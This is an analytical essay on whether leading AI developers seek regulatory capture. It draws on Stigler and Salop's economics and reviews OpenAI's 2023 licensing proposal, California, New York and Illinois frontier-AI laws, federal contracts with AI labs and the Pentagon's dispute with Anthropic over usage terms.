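# Regulatory capture by leading AI developers and the case for a broader range of models

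## How rules meant for safety can protect established firms

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry influences rules, or the officials who enforce them, so that they serve the industry rather than the public. Economists developed the idea by studying railways, trucking and airlines. Critics have often accused AI companies of it since 2023, because the companies that build the most capable systems are among those asking governments for safety rules.

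A few companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, train frontier models, meaning models among the most capable of their time. These companies are incumbents, or firms already established in the market. They warn that powerful models could help people attack computer networks or build weapons. They also sell to governments and advise them. Critics accuse them of ladder-pulling, which means backing rules that they can meet but later entrants cannot.

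Much of the dispute is about how developers release their models. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut users off. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer often cannot monitor use, and malicious users can remove its safeguards, frequently with little computing power, as Ball (2025) acknowledged in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Ball still judged that the benefits of open models at the frontier, for competition, science and the spread of the technology, probably outweighed the added risk at the time, but said this could change. A rule requiring developers to monitor their users might protect the public, the firms that offer closed models, or both. Complying would be routine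 for a closed service, but the rule would be close to a ban on open-weight models.

### What an industry wants from the state

The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Later writers have tied the phrase "regulatory capture" to Stigler, but it appears nowhere in his paper, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

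Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, because a barrier keeps the gain among the firms already there. American oil import quotas raised the price of petroleum products by $5 billion a year or more, though $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry equally well. New refiners would have entered the business to share the cash. Industries also seek outright subsidies, help against substitute products (butter makers against margarine) and help in fixing prices. Voters seldom stop them, because each motorist loses too little from a quota to study it, while refiners follow it closely.

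Rules with a respectable public purpose can also protect established firms. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which protected the roads but also hampered the railways' new competitor. Stigler compared the limits across states and found that they were looser where the roads were better, as a concern for the highways would predict. They were also looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where rail hauls were long, so that trucks threatened the railways less. Road damage cannot explain why Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway between them.

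Stigler's general claim went beyond the evidence. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming first among the paper's weaknesses. Stigler himself called the results of his test on occupational licensing "not robust". Larger firms also do not always have more political influence. The oil quotas favoured small refiners, with the smallest receiving a quota equal to 11.4% of their daily oil input and the largest 3.8%.

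### The airlines that never started

American aviation is a clear example of regulators controlling entry to an industry. In 1938 Congress gave federal officials authority over air fares, routes and safety standards, according to Navasarkian's *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector* (2022), on the Library of Congress's law blog. Sixteen trunk airlines, which flew the main scheduled routes, were then in business. According to FindLaw, the official reasoning was that a young industry needed protection and subsidy to develop. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) took over economic regulation in 1940. By 1971, Stigler wrote, regulators had not let any new trunk line start since 1938. By the mid-1970s the board had turned down nearly a hundred petitions for new service. Limiting entry into new markets was one of the board's three main functions, according to the U.S. Centennial of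 Flight Commission's *Deregulation and Its Consequences*.

The rules also restricted the incumbents. According to an EBSCO reference article, a trunk carrier that wanted to fly a new route had to petition the board, which considered whether the route needed more service and which airline should provide it. The board also regulated fares and mergers. The established airlines gave up a good deal of freedom, and in return no newcomer could undercut them on the main routes.

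Congress removed most of these controls in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to certify aircraft and crews, which shows that a government can regulate safety without limiting which airlines can enter the market. Open entry did not guarantee that new airlines would survive. People Express was gone within a decade under pressure from the big carriers.

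### Raising rivals' costs

Most proposed AI rules impose duties that cost money rather than forbidding new companies outright. The economic analysis of such costs comes from antitrust, where Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, studied how a dominant firm can gain from a measure that costs competitors more than it costs the firm itself. This tactic is cheaper than selling at a loss to drive rivals out. The dominant firm gives up no profit in the short run, doesn't need more money than its rivals, and benefits even if they stay in business, because rivals with higher costs sell less, which lets prices rise. Salop and Scheffman observed that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

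A firm gains from a rule that also binds it when the profit it wins from weakened or absent rivals exceeds its own costs of compliance and delay. In Salop and Scheffman's model, one dominant firm faces a fringe of small competitors. If the firm keeps its output where it was, a rule that raises the fringe's costs lifts the price the firm can charge by

Δp = ΔMC / (1 + e / ((1 − s) × f))

where ΔMC is the rise in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), s is the dominant firm's market share, e measures how sharply buyers cut back when prices rise, and f measures how strongly the small firms' supply responds to price. If Δp is larger than the rise in the dominant firm's own average cost, the firm comes out ahead.

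In a hypothetical example where the dominant firm has half the market, e is 0.5 and f is 2, a rule that adds $9 to the small firms' marginal cost supports a price rise of $6. The dominant firm profits if its own average cost rises by less than $6. If buyers are more ready to leave, so that e is 2, the price rise shrinks to $3. Incumbents should therefore gain little from a burdensome rule if their customers can easily switch to suppliers the rule doesn't cover.

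Many safety duties, such as outside audits, do not fit this model neatly because they cost about the same however many customers a firm has. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that most of the older theory dealt with variable costs. Suppose a law costs every developer $5 million a year in audits, paperwork and staff. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but 10% for one that brings in $50 million, which may be more than its whole profit. The expense does not change what either firm spends to answer one more query, but it affects whether the smaller firm enters the market or stays in it.

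Incumbents can also use regulation more easily against newcomers than against existing rivals. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) treats regulation as an auction in which the firms that would lose from a rule bid against it. Established rivals bid heavily to protect the returns on money they have already invested. A potential entrant has less to lose and bids less, but keeping it out is worth as much to the incumbent, so the paper calls blocking entrants a "better buy" than constraining existing firms.

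It is harder to tell whether delay favors established firms. A startup with nothing else to sell may run out of money during a three-month wait for official tests, while an established firm keeps earning from its previous model. But the firm with the best unreleased model also has the most to lose from waiting, particularly if competitors abroad do not have to wait, so an established firm that asks for delay may be willing to accept a real loss.

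### Sincere allies

A rule that served only incumbents would be hard to defend in public. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays to explain how rules that benefit particular businesses can win wider support. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because their legal competitors had to shut for the day. The two groups did not need to conspire, and a politician could please both by voting for the laws.

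The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many campaigners are "undoubtedly sincere" and that a company may share their worries. It argues that the effect is the same either way, because compliance costs fall hardest on small firms and on firms that do not exist yet. R Street prefers private governance through insurers and voluntary standards bodies, and its essay discusses the dangers of AI rather briefly. That brevity matters because such a coalition can form whether or not the danger is real, so identifying one shows who wants a rule without showing whether the rule is good.

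### Why AI looks vulnerable

Metcalf (2025) gives the fullest statement of this worry in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, arguing that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture even though researchers, politicians and the public support safety rules. As Dickinson (2026) relays it in *Law Proofing the Future*, the argument rests on three features of the industry: the technology changes fast, firms know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

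Dickinson, a law professor who would rather leave AI to the general law of torts, contracts and fraud, argues that regulators lack knowledge for two reasons. Agencies have too few specialists; the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise". Even a well-staffed agency would not know how users behave or how firms tune systems already in service, since much of that knowledge never leaves the company. Officials therefore turn to the firms they are supposed to regulate. A firm will naturally describe its own internal practice as best practice. If that description becomes law, the firm gains an advantage without bribing anyone, because it already complies while a competitor with a different design has to rebuild.

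Stigler conjectured that the more concentrated an industry is, the more it can spend on a campaign for legislation, because each large firm keeps a large share of the reward. How concentrated the AI industry is remains debatable. R Street itself describes the market as contestable, noting that the technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. It argues that this competitive pressure gives firms a motive to seek protection from the state. That may be true, but a market with that many capable firms also has more companies able to lobby against a rule that hurts them.

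Incumbents can also misjudge what a rule will be worth to them. In his newsletter Hardcore Software, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky argues that a leader who asks for regulation believes it has a huge lead and hopes to raise the cost of entry. But his favourite precedent is a mistake the telephone company AT&T made in its 1982 antitrust settlement. It gave up its local networks and kept long-distance calls, which it thought were the future, and mobile phones and the internet then made that business far less valuable. A company that helps to write rules around today's models could make the same mistake.

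### Weak rules, and rules that deserve support

Capture can produce more regulation, but *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that it can equally leave rules weak or prevent them. The US Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, is an example. After the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in 2010, killing eleven workers, federal investigators found that the agency's staff had taken meals, gifts and some illegal payments from oil companies and that inspectors had rubber-stamped reports, according to Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026). AI companies can therefore be accused of capture whether they campaign for a safety law or against one. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists "regulation stifles innovation" among the most common arguments that serve capture.

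Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only when the outcome goes against the public interest, a condition that popular use of the word tends to drop. A rule can be right even if a company wants it for selfish reasons. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises examples from Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective costs a great deal, and large companies bear the cost more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but they also led many small banks to exit. In each case, a rule may both protect the public and reduce competition, and legislators have to decide whether the protection is worth the lost competition.

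There is also an ordinary economic argument for AI rules. Developers under strong competitive pressure have an incentive to do less about risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review backed by some thirty governments. A firm that would like to test for longer may not dare to while its rivals release their products, so it could sincerely want a law that binds all of them. In 2023, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* reported that challengers, as well as market leaders, were asking governments to intervene.

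### Five questions for each case

Motives are hard to observe, but a regulation's design is usually public. Salop and colleagues proposed a test based on design. If a regulation is not a plausible way to raise rivals' costs and win extra profit, an observer can reject the self-interested explanation for it. Neither result would prove whether the rule serves the public. Five questions extend the test to AI.

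1. Who bears the cost? The answer should include staff time and delay as well as fees, and should set them against each firm's revenue. It should also count those who host or adapt open-weight models, who may face duties written with a closed service in mind.

2. Who is exempt? An exemption for small developers removes much of the force of the $5 million example. It may not last: Ball warns that a threshold fixed at today's frontier will in time cover far more models, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

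3. Is the proposer itself constrained? A company that asks for limits on others and none on itself invites suspicion. The reverse is weaker evidence than it looks, since the CAB constrained the trunk airlines for forty years while it kept newcomers away from them. What counts is whether the rule would make the proposer do something costly that it does not do already.

4. Does the measure address the stated danger? The Texas truck limits failed here, because a second railway station does nothing to a road. A measure can also aim at a real danger and miss. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, modelled a developer that builds a general model and a second company that adapts it. In their model, a badly designed minimum standard for safety spending can lower overall safety, because the original developer does less and relies on what the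 law requires of the company downstream.

5. Who writes and enforces it? Regulators will need the developers' knowledge in any case. The risk is greater where the same few firms supply the draft, the technical standard and the inspectors, and smaller where competitors, outside researchers and open-weight developers can contest each of them. Enforcement deserves as much attention as drafting. The Minerals Management Service had inspection rules, and its inspectors signed the forms.

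## OpenAI's 2023 licensing proposal and the state laws that followed

Much of the suspicion that AI companies want regulation for their own benefit dates from 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for rules on his own industry. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, proposed "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain capability level. He was more specific at the hearing (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms, Altman called for a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence, tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by outside experts.

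The effect on competitors depended heavily on where the licensing threshold was set. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest choice was a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, though it would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and gave two examples off the cuff, influencing a person's behaviour or beliefs and helping to create novel biological agents. Startups, researchers and open-source developers below the threshold would face lighter rules, but not complete freedom, because a smaller model can still cause great harm. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and warned against burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not.

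Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who also wanted an agency, explicitly warned the senators about regulatory capture. He said rules could be little more than show and "keep out the little players". Senator Richard Blumenthal doubted that an agency without its own scientific expertise could keep up with the companies' scientists. IBM was unenthusiastic about a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, so established technology companies did not all agree.

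Critics outside the hearing were harsher. On the free-market economics site Econlib, Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro called the plan a bid for protection. They argued that the capital needed to train a leading model already makes entry difficult, and that regulatory capture would make it "virtually impossible", letting OpenAI keep its margins without the expense of constant innovation. Their essay leaves out the lighter treatment Altman proposed for smaller developers, which is a serious omission. But that treatment would end once a challenger reached the frontier and began to threaten OpenAI, and the challenger would then need an official's consent. The Civil Aeronautics Board's barrier to entry also restricted competition mostly on the main routes.

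OpenAI would have had to change little under the proposal. Altman said it had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release, and it already offered its strongest models only as a service. When Kennedy asked who could run the agency, Altman turned down the job and offered to recommend people. But he agreed that the agency should be able to put a company out of business, and he said the licence was for much more powerful future systems, not those of 2023. Congress never created the agency.

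### OpenAI's response to actual bills

OpenAI had already taken a different position in Brussels. In June 2023 TIME published documents it had obtained from the European Commission under freedom-of-information rules, including a white paper that OpenAI had sent to officials in September 2022, while the EU was drafting its AI Act. One proposed amendment would have classed a system as high-risk, and so subject to heavy duties, if it generated text or images that people could mistake for human work. OpenAI objected that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. In May 2023 Altman had also said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but he retracted the remark within days.

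The amendment would have covered small developers of text and image generators as well as OpenAI, and the small developers would have found compliance harder, so OpenAI's opposition to it was not an attempt to keep smaller competitors out. If that opposition was regulatory capture, it was the kind that weakens rules.

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes its two main parts. First, the bill required developers to submit safety plans explaining how they would test for and reduce the risk of "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Second, it gave them a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid such harms,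 and the state's attorney general could sue them for damages if they failed. The final text also required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and it banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for repeat violations. For a model that just met the cost threshold, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

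OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that Congress should set rules for frontier models and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based, and that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the startup incubator Y Combinator also opposed the bill. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, supported it. Anthropic first asked for changes, including the removal of penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. After Wiener accepted several of these changes, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain.

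Companies' positions on SB 1047 did not divide neatly between incumbents and startups. The bill would have applied to OpenAI but to almost no startups, so it would have done little for a company that wanted to burden small rivals. But it threatened open-weight models. A developer's duty of care would have extended to modified copies of its model, unless someone else had spent at least $10 million on the modification, and developers of open-weight models cannot control such copies. Meta, then the leading American publisher of open weights, had good commercial reasons to object, as did startups that built on its models for free.

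Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Limiting a law to large models is the usual way to protect small developers, but Newsom gave that limit as a reason for his veto.

By May 2025 Altman had abandoned the idea of requiring government approval. At a Senate hearing that month on competition with China, he stressed that regulation must not slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025). When Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be, Altman said it would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the session a notable shift in posture. Altman's 2023 proposal for an agency to test models before they went on sale was also a system of prior approval,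 though his defenders can say that he had always reserved licensing for far stronger systems. The public record is not enough to tell whether the change reflects a growing fear of Chinese competition or the interests of a company that gains from looking responsible while rules are hypothetical but bears their costs once they are real.

### From licences to disclosure

After the veto, state legislators dropped most of the liability provisions and kept the disclosure requirements. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026).

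| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE, New York, as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Yearly revenue that triggers the main duties | No test | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
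| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | None | None | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish, and follow, a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, the law defines such a risk as serious injury to more than 50 people or damage of $1 billion. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and not retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns. No official approves the framework or the model. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked the governor to treat developers as compliant if they had signed up to the EU's code of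 practice or to testing with the federal government. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology companies lobbied throughout the process and that the bill lost safety and liability provisions before it passed.

New York's bill started out much tougher. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 used a $100 million threshold for training costs instead of a revenue threshold, exempted academic research at universities, and would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark complained that such large fines for technical violations endangered smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, replied that it didn't cover them. Investors fought the bill more directly. In *The Commerce Clause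 in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) made a16z's case that proposals in California and New York create complex administrative processes whose costs reach far beyond the states' borders and far outweigh the local benefits. A political fund backed by a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later chose Bores as its first target.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that legislators rewrite it. The amendments cut the maximum fines by 90% and, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026), brought the act close to California's law. New York did add an office to oversee the developers. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, called the speed of the change remarkable. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the rewritten act and asked Congress for a federal law.

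Illinois restored one of the lost provisions by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Developers must show the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor's report must address whether the developer has substantially complied. Large developers also pay proportional fees to cover the cost of running the scheme. Amendments on auditors' qualifications, the scope of the audit and the protection of trade secrets addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the campaign group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency, the local station Rewind 93.5 reported. Another amendment ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

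OpenAI now supports the package. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal framework that would write the recent and pending state laws into national law, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The plan appeared in the week that Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The three states had already prepared for such a law. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), their acts let developers meet some obligations by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards.

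The fullest comparison of the three is John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the centre-right American Enterprise Institute. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point because it holds developers to safety commitments and the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This approach also costs the leading labs little, since most had published safety frameworks before any state required one. Someone who fears weak rules more than barriers to entry could fairly ask how much a $1 million fine matters to a company with annual revenue of over $500 million, since the fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

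### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, the White House AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks, a venture investor, said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. He was responding to an essay in which Clark described his fear of increasingly powerful AI systems.

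Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later, pointing out that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue under $500 million from its main requirements. He said Anthropic had supported that exemption to protect startups and had proposed an early version of it. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. This argument is weaker than the one about the exemption, because a company can value startups that buy its model and still prefer that none of them trains a competing one.

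The law supports Amodei on the direct burden. A company has to pass both tests to count as a large developer, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms are at the frontier. Anthropic is one of the companies the law binds. The law doesn't cover a startup that adapts someone else's open-weight model, because a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, the required amount of computing. This removes the main threat SB 1047 posed to open-weight models.

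This protection has some gaps. A developer that passes the compute test but earns less than $500 million still has to publish a basic report with each new frontier model and notify California of serious incidents, although the civil penalties apply only to large developers. Revenue includes that of affiliates, so a small lab controlled by a big group counts as large. A startup also takes on the full set of duties as soon as it has grown enough to compete. The hypothetical $5 million a year in compliance costs used earlier would be 1% of revenue for a company just over the threshold. That is a larger share than the largest labs would pay, but it would rarely keep a company out of the market, and the newcomer doesn't have to wait for permission.

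The laws might also burden smaller firms indirectly. Large developers can pass their compliance costs on in higher prices, but the increase would be tiny because it would be spread over so many customers. Corporate buyers could start asking every supplier for the kind of audit that Illinois requires of the largest developers. This seems the likelier route, because buyers' checklists do not exempt firms with low revenue. The audits do not begin until 2028, so nobody can yet measure the effect. Legislators can also lower a threshold later, which would extend the requirements to smaller firms.

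Sacks also conflated different kinds of law when he wrote of a frenzy. The bills that would affect the most companies regulate how businesses use AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas proposal, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system could materially affect a consumer's access to services or jobs. On their reading, these requirements might have applied to posting a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees it. Legislators in at least a dozen states had proposed the same basic framework. Those bills grew out of civil rights law, and Sacks's post did not connect Anthropic to any of them.

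The accusation is partly true. Anthropic helped shape the rules in California and Illinois, and they resemble what it was already doing. But the main duties do not apply to startups, so if Anthropic gains an advantage from the rules, it is more likely to be over large rivals that had invested less in safety work.

### Regulating companies instead of models

The revenue test that protects startups fits a broader argument by Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan that AI statutes should apply to large developers as entities. Their sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or plans to in the current one. American law already regulates many banks and insurers this way, because their products change quickly and a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a sound product risky. Regulators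 approve drugs one at a time because drugs change slowly.

Their case against compute thresholds starts with o1, the model OpenAI released just as Newsom was vetoing SB 1047. Its gains came from training in step-by-step reasoning, and it improved further when it had more computing power to use while answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A fixed threshold also comes to cover lesser models over time, as Ball has warned. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) calls for a definition that changes as the frontier moves.

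Counting the operations is hard. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and legislators have to decide whether to count the repeated work, as well as the computing used to generate artificial training data. Two states with the same threshold could decide differently, so a model could be covered by the law in one state but not the other. Developers would also have a reason to design their training to stay just below the threshold. Company spending is easier for a legislator to follow, and it changes more slowly.

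Some dangers also arise from how a developer operates rather than from the properties of any single model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly and lose it to a foreign government, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Rules about the company's conduct could cover both dangers, which rules about a model would miss.

A high spending threshold could help competition because it exempts small companies and, in Ball and Ramakrishnan's view, reduces the pressure that regulation puts on a market to concentrate. It also lets the government reserve its scarce expertise for the companies that matter most. Politics would determine whether the threshold stayed high, as with a compute threshold.

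Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies even more strongly to this approach. A small company that finds a cheap way to train a dangerous model would escape a spending test, and such a company becomes more plausible as training gets more efficient. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly answer this objection by leaving room for other kinds of regulation, and by arguing that a law's main task for now is to learn about the risks where they are likely to appear first. That is a good reason to begin with the largest developers, but a weaker answer to a danger that a $50 million company could create. Any rule strict enough to deal with that danger would also cover the startups that the exemptions protect.

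The three state laws combine both approaches. They use a compute test to define frontier developers and a revenue test to determine which of them have the main duties, most of which concern the company's own procedures. A very profitable company whose models all stay under 10^26 operations would therefore have no duties under these laws, however capable the models were. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover that company. It would also cover a startup with no revenue that had raised and spent $1 billion, which the states treat as small.

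## Federal contracts and financial help for the leading labs

A government can strengthen established firms without regulating their competitors, by buying from those firms or taking on some of their risk. As Stigler noted, cash subsidies attract new firms. Government contracts attract fewer, because firms often have to qualify for them, which can be a barrier.

### How contracts can entrench a supplier

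The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models also needed separate approval for government cloud systems. Military suppliers should have to show that they can keep secrets, but vetting is another largely fixed cost that is hardest on small firms, and 18 months is a long wait for a startup with little revenue. A firm that already has a clearance can cite it, along with its past work, when it competes for the next contract.

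Officials may also come to depend on a supplier's knowledge. Before Anthropic let outsiders use Mythos, a 2026 model with strong hacking skills, it briefed senior officials at several agencies. Briefing them was responsible, but it meant they were hearing about the model from the company that would supply it. This dependence is limited because the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before it goes into service, and Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

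People also move between government and the labs. Elon Musk spent months cutting federal contracts in 2025, and that July his company xAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). The timing is weak evidence that Musk's position got xAI the award, even though it looks bad, because three rivals won contracts with the same ceiling.

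A supplier could eventually become so important that the government would pay to keep it from failing. Lenders who expect a rescue charge less interest, so the firm would benefit even if no rescue took place. Smaller rivals would have to borrow at the full rate.

### What the labs received

In June 2025 the Pentagon announced an award of up to $200 million to OpenAI. On 14 July its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI with the same ceiling, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. The four contracts could total $800 million, but only if the office exercises all its options (Breaking Defense, 2025), so the Pentagon may have paid much less.

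Other agencies could get the leading products for almost nothing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for the whole government, added Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its main purchasing list. In August 2025 it announced that each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 (GSA, 2025). Within weeks it had also agreed to a $1 price for Claude that covered all three branches of government, and a price of 47 cents per agency for Gemini through 2026.

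In these deals the labs subsidised the government, which benefited taxpayers but could still hurt competition. A startup that needs revenue cannot match a price of $1, and officials who have built their routines around ChatGPT have a reason to stay when the price goes up. It has now gone up, with GSA saying that agencies would pay OpenAI based on usage, at a 50% discount, under a 27-month agreement due to start on 1 October 2026. A critic would have predicted this increase, but any free trial works the same way, and agencies that dislike the new price can turn to Google.

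Help with land, power and taxes is less specific to the labs. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order offering faster permits and federal sites to large data-centre projects in general. Tom's Hardware (2025) reported that OpenAI sought further help, submitting a policy document which proposed that AI data centres and related equipment should qualify for manufacturing incentives. Other companies could also use such an incentive, but the largest builders would gain the most from it.

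### OpenAI's "backstop"

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could support investment in data centres. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) quotes her describing a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". Under a guarantee, the government would repay lenders if the borrower could not. Friar also said that Washington understood AI to be "almost a national strategic asset", according to *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*.

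She took the remark back the same day, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point" (Quartz, *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). On 6 November, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. Sacks said there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and pointed out that the country had at least five major frontier developers. Other officials said the idea was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

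Albergotti (2025) argued in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that no technology company is too big to fail in the way that banks were, because failure is normal in Silicon Valley. His argument is more convincing while several companies can do the same work, and Sacks's reply depends on the same condition. A government with five comparable suppliers can let one go bankrupt, but it would find this much harder with one or two.

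Senator Elizabeth Warren was not reassured. In a letter of 18 November 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), she asked the White House about any plans to prop up AI companies and mentioned that AI executives and donors had given millions of dollars towards Trump's new ballroom. In January 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) released another letter, which said that OpenAI appeared to be "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to make the public share the cost of failure. The episode is evidence of what a senior OpenAI executive was willing to propose, but not that the company received anything. Altman's denial covered only guarantees, so OpenAI could keep asking for tax incentives.

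### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two of them. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term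 into every contract for AI services.

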